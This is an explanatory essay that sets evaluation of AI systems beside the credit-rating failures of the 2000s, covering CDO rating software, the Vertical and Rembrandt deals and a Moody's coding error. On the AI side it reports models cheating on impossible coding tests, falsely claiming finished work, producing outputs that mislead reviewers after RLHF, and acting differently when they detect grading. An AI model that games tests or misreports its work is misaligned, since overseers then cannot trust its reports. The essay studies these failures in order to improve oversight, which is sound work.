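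After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 tests if the system fails once. Even that rate may not be reassuring for a system in wide use, because a system that performs a million tasks a day would fail 100 times a day on average.

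The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and representative of actual use. If a developer writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one 300 times, it has 30,000 tests. But if the wording never affects the outcome, they are only as informative as 100 tests, and the bound is 3 percent. S&P's sample of 2.8 million loans had a similar weakness, because it covered few economic conditions.

The conditions that tests leave out can matter more than the number of tests. Suppose 2 percent of a system's tasks are of a kind the tests never cover, and the system fails on a tenth of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 500, no matter how many tests it has passed on the other tasks. An AI system that behaves differently when it recognises a test creates the same kind of gap, and adding tests it can recognise will not close it.

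Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk of rare failures without waiting for them to happen. For each query, they estimate the probability that a model would respond with a particular harmful behaviour. They found that the highest probability in a sample rises in a regular way as the sample grows, and they extended that trend to forecast the risk across up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. This makes much better use of each test than counting failures does, and researchers can check the forecasts against larger samples, which Moody's could not do with its worst scenario. But the method assumes that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers did, so it cannot replace evidence about conditions missing from the sample.

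Together, the 3/*n* rule and Pollanen's formula give the number of tests needed to certify a reviewer. Suppose that 90 percent of the code changes an AI system submits are sound and that a company wants 99.9 percent of approved changes to be sound. The reviewer must be 111 times as likely to approve a sound change as an unsound one. If it approves 95 percent of the sound changes, it can approve no more than about 0.86 percent of the unsound ones. To show this, the company could plant flaws in about 350 changes and confirm that the reviewer catches every one. This is feasible for ordinary software if the planted flaws are as hard to spot as real ones. A rating agency that needed a ratio of 10,000 would have had to reject some 30,000 securities known to be unsound without approving any, but banks issued only 727 ABS CDOs in total.

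### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Training can rely on extrapolation too. In weak-to-strong generalisation, developers train a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor and hope that it will be more accurate than those labels. The strong model may already have most of the relevant knowledge, so the labels may only need to show it which task to perform. But it may instead learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes.

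Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

Each term is a score on the same test. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the strong model scores 75 percent after training on the supervisor's labels, and it would have scored 90 percent after training on correct labels, the PGR is 15/30, or 50 percent. A PGR of zero means the strong model did no better than its supervisor.

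Strong models usually did better than their supervisors. On a set of language tasks, with the largest gap between the two models, ordinary training gave a typical PGR of about 25 percent. Rewarding the strong model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor, raised this to nearly 80 percent. When the task was to predict which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer, ordinary training gave a PGR of only about 10 percent. Burns and colleagues also warned that the experiments might overstate how well the method works. The models had learned from text by people who could do such tasks, but the most important knowledge of a future system may not appear in any human writing. A more capable model may also be better at imitating human errors.

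The models in those experiments are long out of date, but researchers still use the measure. In 2026 Wen and colleagues had AI agents do research aimed at improving PGR. Bowkis and colleagues cite this as an example of agents optimising a measure that people designed. Automation suits this kind of work because every attempt produces a score. But the best of hundreds of attempts will owe part of its score to luck, so researchers need to test it again on new tasks.

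Calculating a PGR requires correct answers, but the method is meant for tasks where nobody has them. Bowkis and colleagues make this their main objection to relying on generalisation in safety research. Suppose developers want an AI agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They cannot easily grade such designs, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests instead. The agent may learn a lot about what drives a model's behaviour. But if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, so will anything the agent learned from them, and nobody can check how well its skill carried over to designing experiments without being able to grade the designs.

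People find it hard to define good writing but can usually recognise it, so they can give a language model reliable feedback on it directly. Bowkis and colleagues therefore argue that models' skill at writing is a poor reason to expect, as some people do, that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will eventually produce good judgment on the rest.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to make generalisation trustworthy. Researchers could understand it well enough to predict when it will work, or they could find better ways to grade the difficult tasks. For experiments on either approach, they suggest using tasks that an expert can grade but a non-expert cannot. The non-expert supervises the AI system, and the expert's grades then show whether the system learned the task or only learned to satisfy its supervisor. Research projects completed after a model's training data ends could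 serve the same purpose, because people know the results but the model was not trained on them.

Such experiments can expose a method that does not work and measure how quickly performance declines as the supervisor becomes less competent relative to the task. Like the regional slumps in the mortgage data, however, they are milder than the case that matters most. A method that works when a non-expert stands in for an expert may still fail when no expert can grade the work. Researchers could look for early signs of this by widening the gap between the supervisor's ability and the task in steps, from a student supervising work that a specialist can grade to a specialist supervising work that only a large team could check over several months. If the PGR falls steadily as the gap widens, they have a reason not to rely on the method beyond the widest gap they tested.

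## Securities and AI outputs shaped to pass an evaluation

An evaluator who does well on ordinary cases may do much worse on candidates that someone has reworked until they pass. Suppose a reviewer approves all sound code and 5 percent of flawed code. If a developer rewrites a flawed piece after each rejection without removing the flaw, and each version has an independent 5 percent chance of approval, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The ratio *S*/*F* in Pollanen's formula falls from 20 to 1.6, even though the reviewer is as careful as before.

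Real revisions are not independent. Repeated attempts achieve little if the reviewer spots the same flaw every time, but much more if each rejection shows the developer what to change. Many revisions also remove the flaw, as review is meant to do. The danger is greatest when it is easier to change the features the evaluator measures than to improve the work.

### Fitting pools to the rating software

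The rating agencies published their criteria, and S&P gave its rating software, CDO Evaluator, to the banks that arranged CDOs. *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) explains that arrangers could see how a change to a deal would affect the amount of debt at each rating before S&P's rating committee began its review. The software also showed what percentage of the pool an arranger could remove, or had to add, to have just enough support for a given rating.

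To earn as much as possible from the difference in interest, arrangers could adjust the pool and tranches until the software allowed no more AAA debt, and an arranger who disliked one agency's result could try another agency. Octagon Investment Partners V, a $300 million deal from 2003, turned loans with an average rating of BB− into debt that was 79 percent AAA. After the sale, the issuer had to run another S&P program whenever it bought or sold loans, to confirm that the pool still passed.

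Mortgage lenders had similar incentives. MacKenzie describes how agencies compared each pool with a benchmark and applied set penalties and rewards for the differences, which made the required cushion thicker or thinner. One penalty applied to pools concentrated in a single region, so lenders that operated nationwide spread their pools as widely as possible. They met the criterion honestly, and this protected each bond against a regional slump, as the agencies intended. But it also made the bonds poor material for a CDO, because it left little further diversification for the CDO to add.

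### Two pools with the same average credit score

A target for a summary statistic is easy to meet without reducing risk. Asset Securitization Report's *Moody's Tackles FICO Averages* gives an example from Moody's in which about 1.59 percent of loans to borrowers with a FICO score of 700 became at least 90 days late, compared with 7.69 percent at a score of 600. The example implies a rate of about 0.14 percent at 800. The last row of the table applies the same rates to a more extreme mix of scores.

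| Pool of six loans | Average score | Expected share of bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Six at 700 | 700 | 1.59% |
| Two each at 600, 700 and 800 | 700 | 3.14% |
| Three at 600 and three at 800 | 700 | 3.9% |

The average hides the difference because a drop in score raises risk more than an equal increase lowers it. Replacing a 700 borrower with a 600 borrower adds 6.1 percentage points to the chance of a bad loan, while replacing another 700 borrower with an 800 borrower removes less than 1.5 points. Moody's proposed adjusting the average for the spread of scores, which gave the pool in the middle row a score of 660.

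By April 2006, issuers were mixing a wider range of credit scores in subprime bonds, and investors had begun to examine the loans more closely, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Emergence of 'Barbell' Credit Scores in More Subprime MBS* (2006). This does not show that the issuers were trying to win better ratings. Since the mid-1990s, the rating agencies had also been developing models that assessed each loan separately, and a misleading average would not distort the results of a sound model of that kind. Investors who read only the summary figures in the offering documents were more likely to be misled. Specialist buyers of BBB bonds sometimes found large pockets of risky mortgages that those figures had concealed.

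### 531 deals, four main structures

If arrangers were all fitting deals to the same model, the deals should look alike. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this with S&P's reports on 531 CLOs, or pools of company loans, which arrangers issued between 2000 and September 2007 and divided into 3,912 tranches. Sixty-three percent of the deals used one of four combinations of ratings, and 40 percent used the most common one. All but one of the deals had a AAA tranche, which made up between 68 and 75 percent of the deal in the middle half of the sample. The underlying loans had an average rating of B+, well below investment grade.

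Benmelech and Dlugosz found no link between a deal's structure and the quality of its pool, but they compared pools that averaged B with pools that averaged BB, and very few averaged BB. Their finer grades do suggest a link. In the third most common structure, 49 percent of pools averaged B rather than B+, and the median AAA share was 67 percent. In the fourth, no pool averaged below B+, and the median AAA share was 76 percent. Arrangers seem to have used standard structures but fitted the amount of AAA debt to the loans, as one would expect if they were working from the software.

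Arrangers did not always design deals to only just meet S&P's requirements. S&P required the median AAA tranche to survive defaults on 40.6 percent of the pool, and by the arrangers' own cash-flow models it could survive 48.5 percent. The margin was smaller for BBB tranches, with medians of 26.2 percent required and 28.2 percent achieved. Investors' preferences also explain some of the uniformity among deals, since a standard deal takes less time to analyse. About 60 percent of the deals capped other structured securities, typically at 5 percent of the pool, although S&P's model had no extra penalty above that level.

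Uniform deals were dangerous because any mistake in the model affected all of them. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) argues that errors in the rating model compounded across the many CDOs that issuers had used it to structure. The harm depended on the size of the error. No AAA tranche of a CLO has ever lost principal, even though arrangers tuned these deals too. The inputs for mortgage bonds were far worse. According to figures MacKenzie reproduces, S&P's software gave a BBB bond a 0.49 percent chance of default within three years. By July 2009, 56 percent of the BBB subprime bonds issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted. An arranger could therefore follow the criteria exactly and produce a CDO with almost no chance of surviving the slump.

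### Training on human approval

AI developers do something similar when they train on people's approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the reward modelling described earlier to a language model's answers. If people tend to approve of certain kinds of wrong answers, training rewards the model for producing them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early measurement of this effect, using two small open models that are long out of date. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Reviewers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs, and reviewers had ten minutes to decide whether each one was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests.

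The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers for the questions and 10 engineering and computer science students for the programs, and paid them more for correct verdicts. Reviewers did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. To determine which outputs were correct, the researchers used answers that several people had given to the questions without a time limit, and an average of 34 tests per programming problem.

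The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One predicted the preferences of people who compare chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena, and the other predicted people's judgments of similar answers and arguments. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had usually relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs that reviewers approved |
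|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of outputs that were actually correct barely changed. In the second row, reviewers ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it fairly compares how convincing the wrong outputs were. In Pollanen's formula, *S*/*F* would have been at most 3.4 before training and 2.1 afterwards, even if reviewers had approved every correct program. The company in the earlier code review example needed a ratio of 111.

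Carelessness does not explain the result, since reviewers of the questions used their full three minutes both times and reviewers of the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. The error rate rose for nine of the ten programming reviewers, although with so few people the result is only just statistically significant. A bigger limitation is that the experiment did not vary the short time limits or the reviewers' skill, so it does not show how a specialist with a whole day would have done.

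### Cheating and false reports in newer models

Newer models are far more capable but still produce work that looks finished when it is not. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs that Feldman and Karbasi reported in 2025. They also cite findings from the same year by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that models exploited flaws in how researchers scored their work. This behaviour appears to become more common as tasks get harder.

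Cheating is relatively easy to measure on impossible coding tasks, because no program can pass the tests without cheating. The right response is to report that the task cannot be done. Developers publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card. The figure for Opus 4.7 comes from that model's own card, as cited by Bowkis and colleagues.

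| Model and type of impossible task | Cheating rate | Rate with an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, coding | 45% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, using a computer | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 in every comparison, but small differences may be due to chance. The coding rates are all consistent with a set of 40 problems, in which case 45.0 and 37.5 percent are only three problems apart. The instruction not to cheat helped in three of the four comparisons, but when Opus 4.6 was using a computer, it cheated more often with the instruction than without it.

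A false report of success can do as much harm as cheating, because people often use the report to decide whether to look further. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which reports that the model falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29 percent of samples. Suppose a model makes false claims at that rate on impossible tasks, but completes every possible task and accurately reports doing so. If 10 percent of its tasks are impossible, about 3 percent of its reports of success are false. If half are impossible, about 22 percent are. A user who came to trust the reports on easy work would therefore trust them too much on hard work, even though the model had not changed.

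Developers can reduce these rates. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system card puts the rate of dishonest coding summaries at 4.6 percent for Fable 5, compared with 65.2 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6. But the article also reports that Fable 5 behaves differently when it detects that it is being graded, so the rate in ordinary use may differ.

### Why nobody has to intend it

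Some bankers knowingly exploited the ratings, but an arranger who believed the ratings were right could also produce a misleading AAA tranche by making the changes that the software showed would support more AAA debt. The banks that kept AAA tranches apparently believed the ratings were right.

Training can also produce misleading work without any plan to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training a model on reviewers' approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. Reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 30 percent of the subtle ones, or 60 in all. If training removes exactly the kinds of error they caught, the model makes 5 obvious errors and 35 subtle ones on the same work. Reviewers catch 15 of those 40, so their success rate falls from 60 to 37.5 percent because most of the remaining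 errors are subtle.

In this example the model has still improved, and undetected errors have fallen from 40 to 25. A falling detection rate therefore doesn't prove that training has done harm. Wen and colleagues' results are more worrying because the trained models made about as many errors as before, and reviewers approved more of them.

The absence of intent also affects which safeguards work. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It was nearly perfect (AUC 0.993) at detecting bad code from a model that other researchers had trained to write it when a hidden trigger appeared, but it did little better than chance on the model trained with ordinary RLHF. The summary of the Mythos Preview card reports no sign of unexpected coherent goals, although the model cheated on more than a third of the impossible coding problems. Ruling out a hidden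 plan is useful for other reasons, but it does not show that a particular piece of work is sound.

### What the remedies cost

An evaluator can keep its criteria secret. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys home loans, was among those worried that revealing how credit-scoring models worked would invite fraud, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Mortgage Scoring Adds Value to MBS*. But secrecy also stops outsiders from finding the evaluator's mistakes, whereas critics could find mistakes in the correlations that S&P published. It also prevents honest developers from knowing what to fix.

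Keeping the criteria secret may not protect the evaluator for long, because each published verdict reveals something about them. Secrecy can fail even without such leaks. In Wen and colleagues' study, the programming model never saw the tests that reviewers wrote, but its wrong programs often passed them because it had been trained on two simple tests with similar gaps.

Changing the test works better if the new one misses different flaws. In the example of the 20 rewritten versions, suppose the reviewer runs a second, independent check on any version that passes the first, and this check also approves 5 percent of flawed code. The chance of approving a flawed version falls from 64 to 3.2 percent. But if the developer can keep revising after failing the second check, the code can end up shaped to pass that one too. Evaluators therefore need a steady supply of new checks, because they can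 use each one only a few times, and good checks for difficult work take a lot of work to write.

New tests also make results harder to compare. In December 2005 S&P changed the correlations in its software from 0.30 to 0.15 for companies in the same industry, and from 0 to 0.05 for companies in different industries. The same pool of loans could then support a different amount of AAA debt. AI developers face the same difficulty when they replace a test. A lower cheating rate on the new test may mean that the model has improved or only that the tasks are different, so developers have to run both tests on some of the same models.

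The third option is to reward work that evaluators can check reliably. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on true correctness instead of a substitute for human approval, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled reviewers much less often. But reliable rewards are hard to produce. Settling the answers to the reading questions took several people working without a time limit, and for many research tasks there is no known answer to compare with.

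Developers could give AI agents more of the work that is easy to check and keep the rest for people, but this would slow research that depends on difficult judgments. The two kinds of work are also hard to separate. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches another model for dangerous behaviour. Its code may run correctly and its results may be reproducible, but the agent still has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up each test and how to interpret what the model does. If developers reward only the parts they can check, they do not directly correct those choices.

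## Workload, fees and borrowed inputs inside the rating agencies

A bank that had designed a CDO around the rating software still needed approval from the agency's staff, who could ask for documents, demand changes or refuse a rating. Internal emails and later testimony show that some staff doubted the deals they were working on, and that the agencies rated those deals anyway.

### From the bank's first call to the rating letter

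*Statement of Gary Witt* (2010) describes how Moody's rated CDOs. Witt was a managing director in its CDO group from March 2004 to September 2005. A month or two before a planned sale, a banker called the director responsible for that type of CDO. The director assigned a quantitative analyst and a lawyer, who worked through the deal with the bank in calls, visits and emails. For an ABS CDO, the quantitative analyst produced about a hundred estimates of expected loss, using different assumptions about interest rates, early repayment and the timing of defaults. These were converted into ratings using guidelines. A committee, usually chaired by the director, decided the ratings, and Moody's sent a rating letter just before the sale closed.

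Offering documents typically made the sale conditional on each tranche receiving a particular rating. The bank therefore had to know the ratings well in advance, so bankers and rating analysts worked together while the deal was still being structured. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, add that the pool was often incomplete when the analyst assessed it. If the bank and the agency could not agree on the assumptions, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another agency.

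### Ten days to rate Vertical

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) uses internal emails to trace S&P's handling of Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1, a deal arranged by the Swiss bank UBS. On March 30, 2007, an S&P analyst wrote that UBS wanted to close in ten days, but that its banker had refused for the third time to model the cash flows according to the contract and S&P's criteria. On April 5, a manager warned colleagues that the analysts thought a smooth closing was unlikely. A senior director saw no reason to put up with this and added that the deals were "likely not to perform."

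The analysts left the stress tests and some of the fees out of the cash-flow model, but a tranche due to receive a BBB rating still failed by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). After another day's work, one of them found and corrected a mistake that had made the model "more punitive than necessary", and the tranche passed.

S&P issued its ratings on April 10. Eight of the nine tranches were investment grade, including three rated AAA. Moody's gave similar ratings, but by October it had downgraded all but one of the tranches to junk. The CDO went into liquidation in 2008, and S&P eventually moved all nine tranches to D, its grade for securities in default. A hedge fund that had bought some of the tranches sued, and found UBS emails that called the investment-grade securities "crap".

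The correction to the model may have been right, but checking is biased if analysts look hard for mistakes only when a deal fails. Suppose 100 deals deserve to pass and 100 deserve to fail, and modelling mistakes reverse the result for 20 in each group. If analysts recheck every failure, they find the 20 good deals that wrongly failed. They don't recheck the 20 bad deals that passed, so all the remaining mistakes favour the banks, even though every correction was justified.

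Vijay Raghavan (2019), in *Rating Analyst Degrees of Freedom*, compares rating analysts' discretion to a problem in experimental psychology. In a simulation with random data, the freedom to choose among outcome measures, sample sizes, control variables and experimental conditions produced at least one false "significant" finding 61 percent of the time, instead of the nominal 5 percent. Researchers can get such results without cheating. Raghavan argues that a rating built on favourable choices is similarly easy to justify afterwards, so regulators often cannot tell an honest mistake from bad faith.

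Committee votes should have been a check on the analysts' choices, but they did not always leave a record that anyone could examine. In May 2005 an S&P analyst complained that three people had voted against a decision in writing, but four others had reportedly voted for it. The analyst did not know who the four were or why they had voted that way.

### Less than five days per deal

According to an analyst in Moody's CDO group, the group had seven lawyers and rated about 40 to 60 deals in 1999, and had about twelve lawyers and rated more than 600 deals in 2006. Assuming one lawyer per deal and 230 working days in a year, a lawyer had an average of 27 to 40 days for each deal in 1999 and less than five in 2006.

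SEC examiners found that the number of CDO deals grew by 700 percent at Moody's and by more than 900 percent at S&P between 2002 and 2006. Their July 2008 report, summarised in *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS*, found that staffing at two agencies had apparently not kept up with the growth in CDOs. Two agencies had also issued ratings while issues raised by their own analysts were still open.

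Shortcuts taken under time pressure also weakened later reviews. Richard Michalek, a lawyer in Moody's CDO group, worried in 2006 that Credit Suisse was taking advantage of "light" reviews and a growing sense of precedent. Moody's had accepted a stopgap for one deal only. When the next deal arrived, the bank said it had not found a better solution and asked Moody's to accept the stopgap again.

Lack of time affected the models too. Witt told Senate investigators that he had to work nights and weekends to improve Moody's treatment of correlation, because he spent the working week rating deals. Moody's adopted part of his proposal in June 2005. The company generally obtained no new loan data for its mortgage model from 2002 to 2006.

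Old ratings received even less attention. In July 2006 S&P began to require 40 percent more protection for new subprime bonds, but it did not rerun its existing ratings through the new model. S&P told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that a pool's actual performance was a better guide. But in an October 2005 email, an S&P manager had given other reasons for not rechecking old deals after a change of method: too few staff, missing cash-flow models, and the market disruption that widespread rating changes could cause. As a result, two similar bonds could have the same rating even though S&P had judged them by different standards.

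The agencies could have afforded more people. Raiter told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations at its 2010 hearing that revenue in S&P's residential mortgage group grew tenfold between 1995 and 2005, and the number of ratings five- or sixfold, without a similar increase in staff. Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, admitted that his staff were working longer hours than the company wanted and said it could not fill open positions as fast as the market grew. Slow hiring may explain a temporary shortage, but Moody's staff had been raising concerns about their workload since 2002.

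### The price of being difficult

Thorough analysts also took up more of the banks' time and increased their legal fees. Michalek testified that Brian Clarkson, then the new head of structured finance at Moody's, had asked banks which analysts were difficult and told Michalek that he was one of them. He said Clarkson also described firing another analyst after complaints from clients, and asked Michalek why he should keep his job.

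In late 2004 or early 2005, a banker at Goldman Sachs asked Witt not to assign Michalek to the bank's CDOs for a year and threatened to call Witt's superiors if he refused. Witt considered Michalek exceptionally thorough and feared that a complaint would get him fired. He and Michalek agreed to the request so that Moody's could still use Michalek's skills elsewhere. The decision was reasonable for both of them, but Goldman had removed a demanding reviewer without having to show that he had made a mistake.

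Mark Froeba (2010), another former Moody's employee, testified that analysts heard of whole groups losing their jobs for "identifying risks and describing them accurately". He relied partly on a newspaper report that Clarkson had quadrupled Moody's share of the mortgage-bond market by firing or transferring nearly all the analysts in the group that covered it.

Eric Kolchinsky, who managed Moody's ABS CDO ratings from 2005 to 2007, described less direct pressure in a *Lessons Learned* interview with Kasoff and Lieber (2022). Directors emailed him about market share and asked why his group had missed particular deals. Nobody told him to make a deal work, but managers occasionally lost their jobs, and he drew his own conclusions. In October 2007, when Moody's was downgrading CDOs every day, a director emailed to ask whether a fall in market share from more than 98 percent to 94 percent was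 a reason for concern.

Kolchinsky also recalled how lost business affected the choice of model. Moody's binomial method replaced a real pool with a smaller number of identical bonds that defaulted independently, often around 12 for CDOs of mortgage bonds. With 12 bonds, each default removed a twelfth of the pool, so small changes to a deal could have large effects. Suppose each bond has a 2 percent chance of default and nothing is recovered. A tranche with a 25 percent cushion survives three defaults, and its chance of a loss is 0.007 percent. If the cushion is slightly thinner, three defaults cause a loss, and the chance rises to 0.15 percent.

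The binomial method gave senior tranches lower ratings than banks wanted, and Moody's lost deals. Moody's then moved to simulation models, which gave higher ratings, and Kolchinsky said that it rarely missed a deal afterwards. The change also had good technical reasons, since he thought the binomial method had no statistical basis for this use. But an agency that looks for a better model because it is losing customers is unlikely to choose a stricter one.

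Witt explains the recovery in market share differently. He thinks Moody's had lost CDOs mainly because it had not rated many of the mortgage bonds in their pools, and that it regained business after S&P tightened its interest-rate assumptions in 2005. He also understood his instructions as getting the ratings right first and maximising profits second. He could lose deals if he could explain why Moody's was right and its competitors were wrong. He cites the group that rated commercial mortgage bonds, which tightened its standards early in the financial crisis and, as he recalls, saw its market share fall from 75 to 25 percent. His example suggests that Moody's was sometimes willing to sacrifice revenue for accuracy, though the group made the change only when it could point to trouble in the market.

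In at least one case, a bank openly bargained over ratings while negotiating a fee. In June 2007 Moody's wanted a higher fee for rating Belden Point, a complicated CDO from Merrill Lynch. Merrill agreed to the fee on the assumption that Moody's would work toward "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". Moody's replied that analysis should be independent of any discussion about fees.

### Larger AAA tranches than the model supported

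Individual emails cannot show how often the agencies stretched their standards. Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three major agencies. For each deal, they compared the share that the agency's model supported as AAA with the share that the agency rated AAA.

In 84 percent of deals, the AAA share was larger than the model supported. The average difference was 12.1 percentage points, and the difference was largest for the deals that did worst in the model.

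| Deals grouped by the AAA share the model supported | Model | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | 69.4% | 26.8 points |
| Highest fifth | 85.3% | 85.3% | About 0 |

In the lowest fifth of deals, the model required a cushion of 57.4 percent below the AAA debt, but the average deal had only 30.6 percent. Neither the managers' experience nor insurance and other protections explained the differences.

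Some of this pattern is arithmetic, since the deals with the lowest model results would show the largest adjustments if every deal ended up with the same AAA share. But a uniform AAA share would itself be a problem, because the share should depend on the quality of the pool. By July 2009, the agency had downgraded deals with larger adjustments more than others. If committees had made those adjustments because they knew something that the model left out, the deals should have done no worse than others. Actual losses would be stronger evidence than downgrades.

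Griffin and Tang also checked whether the AAA tranches met the agency's own limit for the probability of default. Before April 2007, only 1.4 percent did, and more than nine in ten met only the limit for AA. They estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its limits, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average and worth about $86 billion less in total.

These results are hard to reconcile with Witt's account of committees that relied mainly on model results and were constrained by published methods. His account covers one type of CDO at Moody's over 18 months, while the study covers eleven years and many types of deal. A published method can constrain a committee only if outsiders can see when the committee has departed from it.

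### The Rembrandt notes

In a case that reached the Federal Court of Australia, S&P took a crucial input from the bank whose product it was rating, whereas the agencies in the cases discussed so far had at least chosen their own inputs.

The Dutch bank ABN AMRO designed the Rembrandt notes in 2006. They were constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs), which earn money by selling insurance against defaults in large indices of company debt. The price of this insurance, called the spread, rises when investors worry more about defaults. According to an SEC report (2010), a CPDO typically replaced its contracts every six months, and any change in the spread produced a gain or loss multiplied by its leverage. After a loss, a CPDO raised its leverage to try to recover it.

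The safety of the notes therefore depended on how much the spread was likely to move. ABN AMRO told S&P that the spread's historical volatility was about 15 percent a year, when it was about 28 percent. S&P used ABN AMRO's figure without calculating the volatility itself and rated the notes AAA.

A simplified calculation shows how much the volatility figure mattered. Suppose the logarithm of the spread follows a bell curve with no upward or downward trend. At 15 percent volatility, the chance that the spread has at least doubled after a year is about 1 in 500,000. At 28 percent, it is about 1 in 150. If a CPDO has ten times leverage and loses 4.5 percent of the amount insured for each percentage-point rise in the spread, it loses 18 percent of its capital when the spread doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 percent.

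A company called Local Government Financial Services (LGFS) bought Rembrandt notes and sold many of them to local councils in New South Wales. Spreads rose sharply in the financial crisis, and the councils got back less than a tenth of their money. They sued S&P, ABN AMRO and LGFS.

Justice Jayne Jagot ruled for the councils in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services* (2012). She accepted that a rating is an opinion, but held that publishing it implied that S&P had reasonable grounds for the opinion and had taken reasonable care in forming it. She found that both implications were false, that no reasonably competent agency could have rated the notes AAA, and that S&P's conduct was negligent and misleading. The court also held ABN AMRO and LGFS liable and divided responsibility equally among the three. In 2014 the Full Court upheld the ruling against S&P, including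 the finding that it owed a duty of care to investors with whom it had no contract.

This input was easy to check, unlike the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, because S&P could have calculated the volatility from past index prices. An outside evaluator takes the same risk by accepting an AI developer's own figure for its system's failure rate without rerunning any of the tests.

### A coding error at Moody's

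Moody's made a different mistake in rating CPDOs. It rated its first CPDO Aaa in September 2006, using a new model, and had rated eleven more by the end of the year. In January 2007 one of its analysts in New York found a coding error while investigating why the model's results differed from those of a bank's model. The error had raised the results for eleven of the twelve CPDOs by 1.5 to 3.5 notches, or steps on the rating scale. The affected notes had a face value of just under $1 billion.

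Moody's corrected the code on February 12 but did not change the ratings. A committee member had already written about wanting to "minimize ratings impact" rather than allow even "a hint that the model has a bug". On April 27 the committee voted not to downgrade. Most of the notes were performing well, so its members saw no way to justify a downgrade without announcing the error. The SEC found that they also considered the effect on Moody's reputation and on investors who had relied on the ratings, and did not want to confirm a competitor's criticism. Moody's rules barred committees from considering such consequences.

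The committee began to downgrade the notes in January 2008, citing market conditions without mentioning the error. The public learned of the error in May from the *Financial Times*. Moody's then investigated and dismissed three managers. The SEC did not bring a fraud case because it was unsure whether it had jurisdiction over conduct in Europe.

S&P's analysts found and fixed the mistake that hurt Vertical within about a day, while Moody's took a year to begin changing ratings that a mistake had made too high. Two cases at different agencies prove little about how often agencies handled errors this way. But the CPDO case shows that understanding an error does not ensure its prompt correction, since the members of Moody's committee were senior, knew exactly what was wrong and had a corrected model.

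### Two years with almost no new deals

If agencies inflated ratings to win fees, one might expect better ratings when there were no fees to win. Douglas Lucas's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (2023) tests this idea on S&P between July 2007 and June 2009. Lucas was an analyst at UBS until 2008 and then joined Moody's, S&P's main competitor.

Sales of new subprime bonds fell from $509 billion in 2006 to $27 billion in the second half of 2007, and then almost to zero. Sales of new subprime CDOs fell from $182 billion to less than $1 billion over the same period. S&P therefore had almost no new subprime business to gain from generous ratings, but its ratings remained too high. In July 2008 UBS analysts correctly predicted that 257 subprime bonds would lose all their principal. S&P still rated 39 of them, or 15 percent, as investment grade. In February 2009 S&P also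 predicted substantially smaller subprime losses than UBS, JP Morgan, Barclays and Citigroup had predicted two or three months earlier.

Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill. He thinks that because issuers had paid S&P for decades, the company could make money without being good at credit analysis, so its skills had declined.

Lucas has good evidence that the ratings were too high. His main benchmark is his former employer's forecasts, which he might not have chosen if they had been wrong, but the other three banks were also more pessimistic than S&P. His explanation is less certain, because skilled analysts could have been slow to downgrade for other reasons. In July 2007 an S&P executive wrote that the staff who monitored existing ratings could downgrade a security only after it had suffered actual losses, and preferably by no more than three notches at a time. Those limits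 alone would have caused delays. By July 2008, S&P had cut 85 percent of the 257 bonds to junk, which suggests that it was moving in the right direction but too slowly.

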